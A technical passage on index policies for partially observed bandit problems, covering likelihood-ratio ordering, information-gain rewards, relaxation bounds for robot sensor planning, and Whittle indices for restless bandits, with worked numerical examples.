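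With more than two hidden states, a player first has to decide what makes one belief larger than another. Number the states from worst to best. Belief $b$ is at least as large as belief $b'$ in likelihood-ratio order if the ratio $b(x)/b'(x)$ never falls as $x$ rises. To avoid dividing by zero, we can write this as

$$b(i)\,b'(j) \;\le\; b'(i)\,b(j) \qquad \text{for all } i < j.$$

Krishnamurthy gives these examples with three states:

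- $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$ is larger than $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$, because the ratios are 0.5, 0.6 and 5.
- Dividing $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ by $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$ gives ratios of 0.75, 0.4 and 5, which fall and then rise, so neither belief is larger and the two are not comparable.

Likelihood-ratio order does not rank the second pair. The first belief gives more probability to state 3, and also to states 2 and 3 together, so its expected reward is at least as high, but a reading can reverse this. Suppose the reading rules out state 3 and is equally likely in states 1 and 2. The beliefs become $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ and about $(0.44, 0.56, 0)$, and the second is now better. This cannot happen when two beliefs are ranked in likelihood-ratio order, because Bayes' rule multiplies both by the same likelihoods, so the ratio $b(x)/b'(x)$ changes only by a constant factor.

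When there are two hidden states, any two beliefs are comparable. If $b$ puts more probability on the good state than $b'$ does, it puts less on the bad state, so the ratio $b(s)/b'(s)$ is below 1 for the bad state and above 1 for the good one.

Krishnamurthy and Wahlberg proved in *Partially Observed Markov Decision Process Multiarmed Bandits* that the index rises with the belief in this order when four conditions hold:

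1. All arms have the same rewards, transition probabilities and observation probabilities.
2. The reward never falls as the state improves.
3. A better present state gives a larger distribution over the next state, in likelihood-ratio order.
4. A better state gives a larger distribution over the readings, in the same order, once the readings are suitably numbered.

The third and fourth conditions say that each row of the transition or observation matrix is at least as large as the row above it. Mathematicians call such a matrix totally positive of order 2, or TP2. One example is

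$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.3 & 0.4 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The ratios of the second row to the first increase from 0.43 to 2 to 3, and those of the third row to the second increase from 0.33 to 0.5 to 2.33.

With two states, the conditions are easy to meet. We can number the states so that the better one gives the larger reward, and number the readings by how strongly they indicate that state. If all arms share the same model, the only remaining requirement is that the good state is at least as likely to follow itself as to follow the bad state. A watched target that stays with probability 0.9 and appears with probability 0.1 meets this requirement. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for watching a location that holds a target, and 36 locations form identical arms, it only needs to compare the 36 probabilities that each location holds a target.

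The proof uses value iteration for a player with a retirement offer $M$. The induction step assumes that the value with $n$ plays left rises with the belief, then compares a larger belief with a smaller one when $n+1$ plays are left.

1. The larger belief gives at least as much immediate reward, by the second condition.
2. For any given reading it leads to a larger updated belief, by the third condition and Bayes' rule.
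3. It makes high readings more likely, and high readings lead to larger beliefs, by the third and fourth conditions.

The value with $n+1$ plays left therefore also rises with the belief, and so does the limit $V(b, M)$. The index is proportional to the smallest $M$ at which $V(b, M) = M$. A larger belief makes continuing to play more valuable, so the offer needed to make the player retire is at least as large.

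The third condition matters because a bad state can lead to a very good one. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 give rewards of 0, 1 and 10. State 1 always leads to state 3, and states 2 and 3 never change. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an arm known to be in state 1 has index $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and an arm known to be in state 2 has index 1. The second arm has the larger belief and the larger immediate reward, but the player should choose the first.

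Whether the arms are identical also matters. In the earlier example, an unknown arm with an expected reward of 0.5 had a higher index than a known arm that paid 0.8. The two arms follow different models, so comparing beliefs about them doesn't show which has the higher index.

### When beliefs are not comparable

In some problems the beliefs remain comparable throughout. This happens if the player knows each arm's initial state and every reading narrows the state down to two neighbouring states. It also happens if the sensor gives no information, all arms start from the same belief, and one play makes that belief either larger or smaller. In the second case, the player stays on one arm forever if play makes the belief larger, and rotates among the arms if play makes it smaller.

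Otherwise, the order still removes some candidates. An arm whose belief is smaller than another's cannot have a higher index, so the player can ignore it for now. Take three identical arms with beliefs $(0.2, 0.3, 0.5)$, $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$ and $(0.4, 0.5, 0.1)$. The first belief is larger than the third but not comparable with the second, so the player needs to compute indices only for the first two arms.

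The order does not rank every pair of Beta beliefs about Bernoulli arms. An arm with more successes and no more failures than another has the larger belief in this order. But the ratio of the $(4,3)$ density to the $(1,1)$ density rises and then falls, so those two beliefs are not comparable. As shown earlier, $(4,3)$ has the higher mean, but the untried arm, $(1,1)$, has the higher index at $\gamma = 0.9$.

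Krishnamurthy suggests an approximation that avoids indices. Suppose all the beliefs are comparable until the player plays one arm and updates its belief. For each place this arm could take in the ranking, a computer finds the belief closest to the updated one that would fit there. It then replaces the updated belief with the closest of these candidates, and the player plays the arm with the largest belief. With $L$ arms, this requires solving $L$ convex optimisation problems, which is fast. The policy is not optimal in general, because the player acts on a belief that differs from the true one.

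### Why information rewards do not qualify

Mutual information does not, in general, meet the conditions for either shortcut. It does not rise steadily with the probability that a target is present, because there is little to learn about a target that is almost certainly there. It can also rise from one look to the next.

Take a target that never moves and is present with probability 0.05, and a sensor that is wrong 5% of the time. Write $h(q)$ for the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability $q$. The sensor reads "present" with probability $0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, so one look yields

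$$h(0.095) - h(0.05) \approx 0.453 - 0.286 = 0.167 \text{ bits}.$$

An "absent" reading lowers the belief to about 0.003, where another look yields only 0.010 bits. An unexpected "present" reading raises it to 0.5, where another look yields $1 - 0.286 = 0.714$ bits.

Now suppose the player looks again only after a "present" reading. At $\gamma = 0.95$, the information per unit of discounted time is

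$$\frac{0.167 + 0.95 \times 0.095 \times 0.714}{1 + 0.95 \times 0.095} \approx \frac{0.231}{1.090} \approx 0.212 \text{ bits}.$$

This ratio is also the target's index. The second look leaves a belief of 0.05 or 0.95, and by symmetry both have the same index as the starting belief, so continuing would not improve the ratio. If another arm reliably yielded 0.19 bits per look, the one-step greedy policy would choose that arm, while the highest-index rule would choose this target.

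The second look yields an average of only $0.095 \times 0.714 + 0.905 \times 0.010 \approx 0.077$ bits, less than half as much as the first. If the player fixes the number of looks in advance, information has diminishing returns here, a property called submodularity. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses this property to show that greedily choosing a fixed-size set of observations achieves at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

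A player who reacts to readings needs a stronger property, which *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010) calls adaptive submodularity. It means that the expected benefit of a new test cannot rise as observations arrive. The jump from 0.167 to 0.714 bits violates this property. Even when it holds, the paper's guarantees only limit how much worse greedy selection can be than the optimal policy, and do not ensure that greedy selection is optimal.

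Some information rewards qualify. One look with a perfect sensor gives all the information about a stationary target, so every later look yields 0 bits. Rewards also qualify when a fixed quantity has a normal prior of variance $v$ and is measured with independent normal noise of variance $s$. One look yields $\tfrac12 \log_2(1 + v/s)$ bits and reduces the variance to $vs/(v+s)$, whatever the reading. With $v = s = 1$, successive looks yield 0.5, 0.292 and 0.208 bits. If each arm is a separate quantity of this kind, the one-step greedy policy is optimal.

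This depends on having separate arms as well as normal distributions. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) considers linear measurements of one shared signal. The information gain again does not depend on the readings, so deterministic dynamic programming is enough to find an optimal plan. But each measurement changes how much information the others can add, and according to the paper, the greedy policy is not expected to be optimal in general.

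### A counterexample with all the bandit conditions

The next calculation uses Lauri and Ritala's model of targets that move only when watched, with their sensor error of 0.05 and $\gamma = 0.95$. The player looks twice and can choose either target each time.

- Target 1 is known to be absent. When the player watches it, it appears with probability 0.2 if absent and stays with probability 0.8 if present.
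- Target 2 is present with probability 0.2056 at each look, independently of where it was before.

All five conditions on the model hold. Each action concerns one target, idle targets don't move, and each reading depends only on the watched target. The initial beliefs are independent, and the mutual information concerns only the watched target.

For a predicted presence probability $p$, a look yields $h(0.05 + 0.9p) - h(0.05)$ bits. A first look yields $h(0.23) - h(0.05) \approx 0.492$ bits at target 1 and $h(0.23504) - h(0.05) \approx 0.500$ bits at target 2, so the one-step greedy policy looks at target 2 first. This look does not change the policy's next choice, which is target 2 again.

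If the player starts with target 1 instead, there are two possible readings:

| Reading | Probability | Updated belief | Predicted presence at the next look | Bits from looking again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Present" | 0.23 | 0.826 | 0.696 | 0.622 |
| "Absent" | 0.77 | 0.013 | 0.208 | 0.504 |

In both cases another look at target 1 yields more than the 0.500 bits from target 2. The expected second reward is $0.23 \times 0.622 + 0.77 \times 0.504 \approx 0.531$ bits. The two plans compare as follows:

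| Plan | First look | Second look, before discounting | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target 2 twice (one-step greedy) | 0.5003 | 0.5003 | 0.976 |
| Target 1 twice | 0.4916 | 0.5309 | 0.996 |

The first look at target 1 is slightly less informative, but it starts the target moving and leaves the player less sure where it is, so there is more to learn from the second look.

The one-step greedy policy can be suboptimal even without a deadline. With unlimited looks, the predicted probability for target 1 stays between 0.208 and 0.792 after the first look, whatever the readings, so every later look yields at least 0.5036 bits. Watching target 1 forever yields a discounted total of at least 10.06 bits, while the greedy policy stays with target 2 and gets 10.01. The highest-index rule correctly chooses target 1, which has the higher index.

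The result also does not depend on target 2's unusual motion. If target 2 never moves and is present with probability 0.2056, the one-step greedy policy still looks there first and then at target 1, for a total of 0.967 bits. Starting with target 1 still gives 0.996 bits. Both targets' transition probabilities now lie within the range that Lauri and Ritala sampled in their simulations. The one-step greedy policy's value can therefore fall below the optimal value of the relaxed problem, which matters for the bound they use to prune a search.

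These losses are only 2% to 3%, but looking one step ahead can fail completely when actions are informative only in combination. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) compared greedy selection by expected information gain with an exhaustive search over action sequences in four test environments. The first action had an expected gain of zero in all four. The exhaustive search succeeded in every environment, and greedy selection in two. One environment required two different actions in sequence, neither informative alone, and greedy selection never found the pair. In another, greedy selection's success depended on the order in which the program listed tied actions.

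Such problems lack the separate arms of a bandit, so giving each action an index would not solve them either. *MD-BED* (2026) notes that adaptive experimental design typically chooses each experiment for its immediate expected information, whereas methods such as Deep Adaptive Design optimise the whole sequence. Deep Adaptive Design trains a neural network in advance to choose each design from the history of earlier experiments.

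## Dropping movement constraints to obtain a bandit bound

A robot that can only look at nearby locations does not face a bandit problem, because moving towards one target takes it away from others. Dropping the limits on movement may turn the problem into a bandit. The bandit's optimal value is at least that of the original problem, so a planner can use it as an upper bound to rule out poor actions without exploring them fully.

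### A robot with a known position

Lauri and Ritala divide the state into the robot's position $x$, which is known and changes by a fixed rule $x' = f_a(x)$, and the targets $y$, which are hidden. From position $x$ the robot can take only the actions in $A(x)$, and the action determines which target the robot senses. The reward is mutual information, and the planner maximises its expected discounted sum over $T$ decisions.

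Position is only one such limit. Hero and Cochran (2011) point out in *Sensor management* that the physical state of a sensing system, such as the orientation of an aircraft carrying a camera, can restrict what it can sense next.

Movement constraints make choices irrevocable, as in Gittins's car journey, and planning the route can be hard in itself. Guha and Munagala note that bandit problems with switching costs include orienteering, the problem of finding a route of limited length that collects the most reward. Orienteering probably has no fast exact algorithm.

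### Two relaxations and a chain of bounds

Lauri and Ritala remove the limits in two ways:

- The universal-sensor relaxation allows every sensing action at every step. The robot's position no longer matters, so the planner can delete it from the state.
- The k-step relaxation applies when $k$ decisions remain. It keeps only the actions that the robot could reach within $k$ steps, and allows all of them at every remaining step.

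On a six-by-six grid, a robot in a corner with two decisions left can reach six locations. The k-step relaxation then has six arms, while the universal-sensor relaxation has 36.

Write $V^*$ for the optimal value of the original problem, $V_k^*$ and $V_u^*$ for the optimal values of the two relaxations, and $V^G$ for the value of the one-step greedy policy in the original problem. Then, at every belief,

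$$V^G \;\le\; V^* \;\le\; V_k^* \;\le\; V_u^*.$$

The first inequality holds because no policy does better than an optimal one. The second holds because an optimal policy for the original problem can also be followed in the k-step relaxation, which still allows all its actions. The targets, readings and rewards depend on the actions but not directly on the position, so this policy earns the same reward in both problems. Other policies for the relaxation may earn more. The third holds for the same reason, since the universal-sensor relaxation allows every action that the k-step relaxation does.

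This argument holds even if the relaxations are not bandits. But each relaxation is itself a POMDP, so its optimal value may be hard to compute. Lauri and Ritala therefore prove that both relaxations are bandits if the model meets the earlier structural conditions on separate blocks, frozen idle targets, readings and the initial belief. Lauri's *Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty for Sensor Management in Mobile Robotics* (2016) gives a longer proof for the universal-sensor relaxation, assuming an infinite horizon. The planner in the experiments looks at most six decisions ahead, and this difference matters for the bound.

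### Branch and bound

The planner searches the tree of beliefs that the robot can reach. Branch and bound cuts away parts of this tree, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes for POMDPs in general:

1. At a belief where the search stops for the moment, compute a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ on the optimal value. Any policy that the robot can follow gives a lower bound, and a relaxation gives an upper bound.
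2. Pass the bounds up the tree. For action $a$ at belief $b$, with $b'$ as the belief after reading $z$,
$$U(b,a) = r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_z \Pr(z \mid b,a)\, U(b'),$$
and likewise for $L$. The bounds for $b$ itself are the largest $L(b,a)$ and the largest $U(b,a)$ over the allowed actions.
3. Discard action $a$, with everything below it, if $U(b,a) \le L(b,\hat a)$ for some other action $\hat a$.
4. Expand the actions that remain, and repeat until the best action is clear.

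Step 3 is safe because the true value of $a$ is at most $U(b,a)$ and the true value of $\hat a$ is at least $L(b,\hat a)$.

Suppose seven locations lie in a row and each may hold a target that never moves. The robot is at location 3 and has three decisions left. At each decision it stays or moves one location, then checks its current location for a target with a perfect sensor. The first look at a location gives a reward equal to the entropy of the belief about that location, and later looks give nothing. The discount factor is $\gamma = 0.95$.

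| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a target | 0.05 | 0.2 | known | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bits from the first look | 0.286 | 0.722 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 1 |

The one-step greedy policy visits locations 4, 5 and 6. It earns $0.881 + 0.95 \times 0.722 + 0.95^2 \times 0.722 \approx 2.219$ bits, which is a lower bound on the value of moving right.

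Now consider moving left. The robot gets 0.722 bits at location 2 and has two decisions left. Within two steps of location 2 are locations 1 to 4, of which only 4 and 1 have anything left to learn. Rewards here never rise with play, so the relaxed optimum simply takes the larger reward first, for $0.881 + 0.95 \times 0.286 \approx 1.153$ bits. The upper bound for moving left is therefore $0.722 + 0.95 \times 1.153 \approx 1.818$. The same calculation for each first move gives:

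| First move | True value | Upper bound, k-step | Upper bound, universal sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to 2 | 1.517 | 1.818 | 2.467 |
| Stay at 3 | 1.489 | 1.489 | 1.745 |
| Right, to 4 | 2.219 | 2.219 | 2.483 |

With the k-step bound, the planner can immediately discard moving left and staying, since the bounds for both actions are below 2.219. The universal-sensor bound does not rule out moving left, because it lets the robot look at location 7, which is too far away. With this bound, the planner has to search one step further on the left, where the bound falls to 1.896.

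### The experiments with 36 targets

Lauri and Ritala tested the method on the grid of 36 locations described earlier, with one possible target per location, and planned up to six decisions ahead from 1,000 random starting beliefs. Lauri's thesis, from February 2016, repeats these experiments.

In the first experiment, targets moved only when the robot watched them. The search with bounds found the optimal action every time. It often visited far fewer beliefs than the exhaustive search, sometimes about a tenth as many. The k-step bound never led to more visits than the universal-sensor bound.

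Computing the bounds also takes time. In a timing test with targets that moved at a medium rate, exhaustive search was fastest for one or two decisions. Search with the k-step bound was fastest for three or more, and search with the universal-sensor bound was faster than exhaustive search only at five. At best, pruning made planning about ten times faster.

The comparison planner was POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which estimates the value of each action from random simulations of the future but does not bound how far its choice is from the best one. The thesis also tested the one-step greedy policy in the original problem on a separate set of 200 beliefs. The losses below compare the value of the chosen action or policy with the optimum in the cases where the two disagreed.

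| Decisions | POMCP: optimal action | POMCP: mean loss | POMCP: largest loss | One-step greedy: optimal action | One-step greedy: mean loss | One-step greedy: largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 0.006 | 0.050 | 86.0% | 0.034 | 0.121 |
| 4 | 69.1% | 0.026 | 0.140 | 67.0% | 0.042 | 0.334 |
| 6 | 59.1% | 0.038 | 0.202 | 61.5% | 0.064 | 0.359 |

The POMCP figures are for 10,000 simulations per decision. With only ten simulations and six decisions, POMCP chose the optimal action 29.2% of the time, and its largest loss was 0.628. Its losses were small on average but occasionally large, which is a reason to prefer a search with valid bounds when a bad choice would have serious consequences.

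In a second experiment, all targets moved at every step, whether or not they were observed. The relaxations were therefore no longer bandits, though their true optimal values would still have been upper bounds. Lauri and Ritala kept using the one-step greedy value in the relaxed problem to estimate the upper bound. The search still chose the optimal action in 98.8% to 100% of cases, and in at least 99.9% in every setting when it used the estimate from the universal-sensor relaxation. That estimate is usually larger than the k-step estimate, so it is less likely to fall below the true value and make the planner discard the best action.

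### Why the one-step greedy value is not a safe bound

Lauri and Ritala used the same estimate in the first experiment. They justified it by treating the one-step greedy policy as the optimal index policy of the relaxed bandits, which would make its values in those bandits equal to $V_u^*$ and $V_k^*$. But the one-step greedy policy can earn less than the optimum even when all the bandit conditions hold, as the two-target counterexample in the previous section showed.

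A second difficulty is that, with a deadline, even the highest-index rule need not be optimal. Any policy's value in the relaxed problem is a lower bound on the relaxed optimum, so it may be less than the true value of the original problem.

A small example shows how this can make the planner discard the best action. A robot with three decisions left stands between two empty locations. The western one borders targets 1 and 2, which do not border each other, and the eastern one borders target 3. Targets 1 and 2, the sensor and the discount factor are the same as in the version of the counterexample where target 2 never moves. Target 3 is like target 1, but when absent it appears with probability 0.195 instead of 0.2, which is still within the range Lauri and Ritala sampled.

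The first move yields nothing in either direction, and two looks remain. If the robot goes west, its best plan is again to watch target 1 twice, for 0.996 bits, while the one-step greedy policy in the relaxed problem again earns 0.967. If the robot goes east, it can watch target 3 twice, for 0.982 bits. Discounting by one step gives:

| First move | True value | Lower bound | Greedy "upper bound", k-step |
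|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.946 | at most 0.919 | 0.919 |
| East | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.933 |

The planner compares 0.919 with 0.933 and discards the west, which is the better direction.

The loss in this example is just over 1%, and such cases may be rare. The planner can discard the best action only if the greedy value falls short of the relaxed optimum by more than the relaxation adds to the true value. With 36 targets and a robot that moves one location at a time, dropping the movement limits probably adds much more than the greedy policy loses. This may explain why the first experiment had no failures, but 1,000 successes do not prove that the bound is valid.

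The thesis suggests another explanation, since it reports the same results but describes different targets. In the paper, each target had its own transition probabilities, and a watched target stayed with probability 0.8 or more. In the thesis, all targets shared the same probabilities, and a watched target stayed with probability at most 0.5. Lauri proves that under those conditions, the Gittins index rises with the belief that a target is present. The immediate reward also rises with that belief, so the one-step greedy policy chooses the target with the highest index. Apart from the deadline, this supports the bound for the targets in the thesis, but not for the more varied targets in the paper.

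### The infinite-horizon Gittins value

One way to get a safe bound is to ignore the deadline. Let $V_\infty$ be the optimal value of the relaxed bandit when play never ends. The index theorem applies to this problem, and Whittle's formula gives its value from single-arm calculations. If rewards are never negative, a player with unlimited time can follow the best plan for $N$ decisions and lose nothing by continuing. Hence

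$$V^* \;\le\; V_N^* \;\le\; V_\infty,$$

where $V_N^*$ is the relaxed optimum with $N$ decisions left.

Mutual information meets this condition. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues, 2016) uses a more general information gain, the expected reduction in any concave measure of uncertainty. This gain is also never negative, because the possible updated beliefs average to the predicted belief, and concavity then ensures that their average uncertainty cannot exceed the predicted belief's uncertainty.

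The argument doesn't work directly if the reward is minus the remaining uncertainty, because continuing then adds further penalties. Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues prefer that reward for some tasks, such as when a robot must reduce uncertainty about its own position, where information gain can favour a fast, risky motion because the motion creates more uncertainty to remove.

$V_\infty$ can be far too large. At $\gamma = 0.95$, an arm that yields 0.5 bits on every look is worth 10 bits over an infinite horizon but only about 2.65 over six decisions. The bound is much tighter when little is left to learn, because the extra time then adds little.

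### A price for each look

Replacing the limit on the number of looks with a penalty for each look gives a tighter bound. Let $\lambda_t$ be the penalty for a look at step $t$. If a policy looks at exactly one target per step, its discounted penalties sum to $\sum_t \gamma^t \lambda_t$, whichever targets it chooses. Adding this sum back to the penalized value therefore gives the policy's original value.

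Now drop the rule of one look per step, so that the player can look at any number of targets or none. This can only raise the optimal value. Nothing links the targets any more, so the player can plan for each one separately. The result is

$$V_N^* \;\le\; \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \lambda_t \;+\; \sum_i Q_i(\lambda),$$

where $Q_i(\lambda)$ is the largest expected discounted profit from target $i$ alone, after paying for each look. Hu and Frazier (2017), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Index Policy for Finite-Horizon Restless Bandits*, prove this bound and the separation into single-arm problems for identical arms and any number of plays per step. *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) does so for arms that differ. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* describes similar bounds by Brown and Smith, also with one price per period.

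Every choice of prices gives a valid bound, so the planner can stop adjusting them at any time. The bound is convex in the prices, and Hu and Frazier use subgradient descent to minimize it. This method repeatedly raises the price at steps where the single-arm plans include too many plays and lowers it where they include too few.

A simple choice is to set the price to the highest Gittins index. No target is then profitable, so the bound is that index times the discounted number of steps, $(1-\gamma^N)/(1-\gamma)$. The next table compares the safe bounds for two of the first moves in the row of seven locations, using the locations in the k-step relaxation. The planner can discard a move if its bound is at most 2.219.

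| First move | Relaxed optimum | Infinite-horizon value | Price equal to the highest index | Best single price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to 2 | 1.818 | 1.818 | 2.355 | 1.818 |
| Stay at 3 | 1.489 | 2.341 | 1.633 | 1.489 |

The infinite-horizon value rules out moving left, and the highest-index price rules out staying, so the planner can discard both moves by using the smaller of the two bounds for each. The best single price also rules out both. After staying, for example, the best price is 0.722. Two looks then cost $0.722 \times 1.95 \approx 1.408$, and only location 4 makes a profit, of $0.881 - 0.722 = 0.159$. The remaining value is therefore at most 1.567, or 1.489 after discounting by one step.

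Pricing also fixes the problem in the example with three targets. Suppose the robot has gone west and each look costs 0.502. Target 2 is not worth a look because it yields at most 0.500 bits. Watching target 1 twice makes an expected profit of 0.017, and the two payments come to 0.979. These add up to a bound of 0.996, which is exactly what the robot can earn there. The upper bound for going west is therefore 0.946, which is above the 0.933 for going east, so the planner keeps west, the better direction.

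The single-target problems are small. With two possible readings and six decisions, a target that stays still while idle can have at most 63 different beliefs at the planner's decision points. For 36 targets, that makes at most 2,268, compared with about 350,000 in the exhaustive search. But the planner has to repeat the calculation for each new set of prices and at many beliefs in the tree, so it may be worth starting with a rough price and refining it only when two actions are close.

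The pricing argument requires the targets to be independent but allows them to move while idle, so it also gives a safe bound for the second experiment. *Lagrangian Relaxation for Multi-Action Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2025) proves such a bound at every belief for arms whose hidden states change even when the arms are idle.

### Later planners

Planners still use relaxations and bounds. *A^SAR* (Mugford and Gammell, 2025) plans the path of a drone that searches for one missing person or object, and minimises a version of the expected detection time. At each future step, its relaxation lets the drone search any location it could have reached by then. This is tighter than the k-step relaxation, which lets the drone search distant locations immediately. The relaxed problem is not an ordinary bandit, however, because some locations become available only later.

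The bound is computed by always searching the location with the highest chance of detection. For a target that does not move, an exchange argument shows that this greedy rule solves the relaxed problem, because moving a more productive search earlier never hurts. The argument can fail for a drifting target. Suppose the target is in cell A with probability 0.5 and will stay there, or in cell B with probability 0.4 and will scatter over many cells after the first look. The sensor is perfect, and there are two looks. Starting with A leaves the target undetected with probability 0.5 after the first look and almost 0.5 after the second. Starting with B gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. The planner minimises the sum of these probabilities, so B should come first, but the greedy rule starts with A. The greedy sum of about 1.0 is not a valid lower bound, because starting with B attains 0.7.

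Mugford and Gammell tested their planner on simulated objects drifting at sea, so their proof does not fully guarantee its performance in those tests. It still performed well. On four scenarios with paths of 41 to 60 steps, the planner took between 0.9 and 35 seconds at its strictest setting, and the objective was on average 39% lower than for parallel tracks drawn up by a certified search planner. In a field trial on Lake Ontario, a drone following one of the planned paths found a drifting manikin in 150 seconds. The planner can look much further ahead than six steps partly because a detection ends the search. Only one reading leads to further decisions, so the tree branches over movements but not over readings.

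Other planners tighten their bounds only where necessary. The planner in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees* (2026) first solves a simplified problem that leaves out some observations. If the resulting bounds for the actions do not overlap, it can choose the best action immediately. Otherwise, it restores more of the original problem and computes the bounds again.

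## What to do when idle arms keep changing

When the hidden state of an idle arm keeps changing, as in a fading radio channel, the belief about that arm changes too, and the highest-index rule is no longer optimal in general. In 1988 Whittle proposed a different index for these restless bandits. His index policy is usually not optimal either, but the same calculation gives an upper bound on the value of every policy, so a planner can tell how much improvement might still be possible.

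### How an idle belief drifts

An idle arm gives no reading, so its belief update is just the prediction step. If we write the belief as a row vector $b$ and the transition probabilities as a matrix $P$, one idle step changes $b$ to $bP$, and $k$ idle steps change it to $bP^k$.

In *Indexability of Restless Bandit Problems and Optimality of Whittle's Index*, Liu and Zhao (2008) study radio channels that are each either good or bad. A good channel stays good at the next step with probability $p_{11}$, and a bad one becomes good with probability $p_{01}$. At each step a user senses some of the channels, sees their states without error, and earns a reward from each good one.

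Let $b$ now stand for the probability that a channel is good. One idle step changes it to $p_{01} + (p_{11} - p_{01})\,b$, so after $k$ idle steps it is

$$b_k = b^* + (p_{11} - p_{01})^k\,(b_0 - b^*), \qquad b^* = \frac{p_{01}}{1 - p_{11} + p_{01}},$$

where $b^*$ is the long-run probability that the channel is good.

With $p_{11} = 0.8$ and $p_{01} = 0.2$, the belief that an idle channel is good approaches 0.5, and each idle step multiplies its distance from 0.5 by 0.6. After a good reading, the belief for the next step is 0.8. If the user then stays away, it falls to 0.68, 0.608, 0.565 and 0.539. After a bad reading, the belief starts at 0.2 and rises to 0.32, 0.392, 0.435 and 0.461. Ten steps after the reading, the two beliefs are 0.503 and 0.497, so the reading hardly helps to predict the channel's state.

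If $p_{11}$ is smaller than $p_{01}$, the belief alternates between values below and above its long-run value. With $p_{11} = 0.4$ and $p_{01} = 0.8$, the long-run value is 0.571, and the successive beliefs after a good reading are 0.4, 0.64, 0.544 and 0.582.

### Whittle's relaxation

Suppose there are $N$ independent arms and the player must play exactly $M$ of them at every step. Liu (2021), in *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits*, notes a result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that this problem is PSPACE-hard even for arms with finitely many states. Like planning in a general POMDP, it is therefore unlikely to have an efficient exact algorithm. Whittle's approach solves an easier problem instead:

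1. Loosen the limit on plays. The player no longer has to play $M$ arms at every step, only $M$ on average, with later steps discounted. If $K_t$ is the number of arms played at step $t$, the new condition is $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t K_t = M$. Every policy for the original problem meets it, so the best value cannot fall.
2. Put a price on playing, as in the pricing bound of the previous section. Whittle uses the same price at every step, which suits an infinite horizon, and pays it as a subsidy $m$ for each idle arm. This differs from charging $m$ for each play only by a fixed sum.
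3. Split the problem. The player can now solve for each arm alone:
$$V_i(b, m) = \max\Big\{ r_i(b) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V_i(b', m)\big],\;\; m + \gamma\, V_i(bP_i, m) \Big\}.$$
The first option is to play and the second is to rest.
4. Add the values and subtract the subsidies. A policy that plays $M$ arms on average collects subsidies worth $m(N-M)/(1-\gamma)$, so the optimal value $V^*$ of the original problem satisfies
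$$V^* \;\le\; \min_m \Big\{ \sum_i V_i(b_i, m) - \frac{m\,(N-M)}{1-\gamma} \Big\}.$$
5. Read off the index. The Whittle index of an arm is the subsidy at which playing and resting are equally good in its current state.

In the relaxed problem, an optimal policy plays every arm whose index is above the best $m$, and may have to randomize when an index equals that $m$. In the original problem, the player must play exactly $M$ arms at each step, so the Whittle index policy plays the $M$ arms with the highest indices.

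### Why an arm may have no index

The last step assumes that the arm is indexable, meaning that as the subsidy $m$ rises, the set of states where resting is optimal grows from no states to every state and never loses a state. Some arms are not indexable.

Suppose that playing an arm now pays 5 but uses it up, so that it never pays again. Leaving it idle for one step turns it into an arm that pays 1 on every later play. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the choice depends on the subsidy as follows:

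| Subsidy per idle step | Value of playing now | Value of resting now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | Rest |
| 0.8 | 12.2 | 9.8 | Play |
| 6 | 59 | 60 | Rest |

At a subsidy of 0.8, playing is better than resting because playing uses up the arm, and the player can then rest it forever and collect the subsidy at every step. If the player rests the arm first, it is worth playing from then on, so the player collects the subsidy only once. Playing and resting are equally good at subsidies of 0.5 and 5, so the arm has no single index.

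As the subsidy $m$ for resting increases, a plan's value rises at a rate equal to its expected discounted number of idle steps. Indexability can fail only if playing now leads to more discounted idle steps than resting now. Resting gives one idle step immediately, while playing first allows at most $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$ discounted idle steps. This is at most 1 when $\gamma \le 0.5$, and Liu proves indexability in that range for hidden-state arms whose state the player sees exactly on each play. Arms that stay frozen and give no reward while idle are indexable for every $\gamma$, and their Whittle index is the Gittins index.

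### The index of a two-state channel

Liu and Zhao proved that the two-state channel is indexable for all transition probabilities and discount factors. The value of playing is linear in the belief $b$, and the value of resting is convex. For subsidies between 0 and 1, resting is better when the channel is certainly bad and playing is better when it is certainly good, so the two curves cross once. The user should play when the belief is above this crossing point and rest otherwise. Comparing idle times then shows that the threshold rises with the subsidy. Le Ny and colleagues independently found the same index for drones that track targets.

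The formula is simplest when $p_{11} \ge p_{01}$ and the belief lies between $b^*$ and $p_{11}$. If resting is optimal at such a belief, it stays optimal forever, because the idle belief falls towards $b^*$. The alternative is to play for as long as the channel is good and rest forever after the first bad reading. With a reward of 1 for a good channel, this plan earns $b/(1-\gamma p_{11})$ and takes $1 + \gamma b/(1-\gamma p_{11})$ discounted plays. The index is the ratio:

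$$W(b) = \frac{b}{1 - \gamma p_{11} + \gamma b}.$$

With $p_{11} = 1$, this is the Gittins index of the arm that is good or bad forever.

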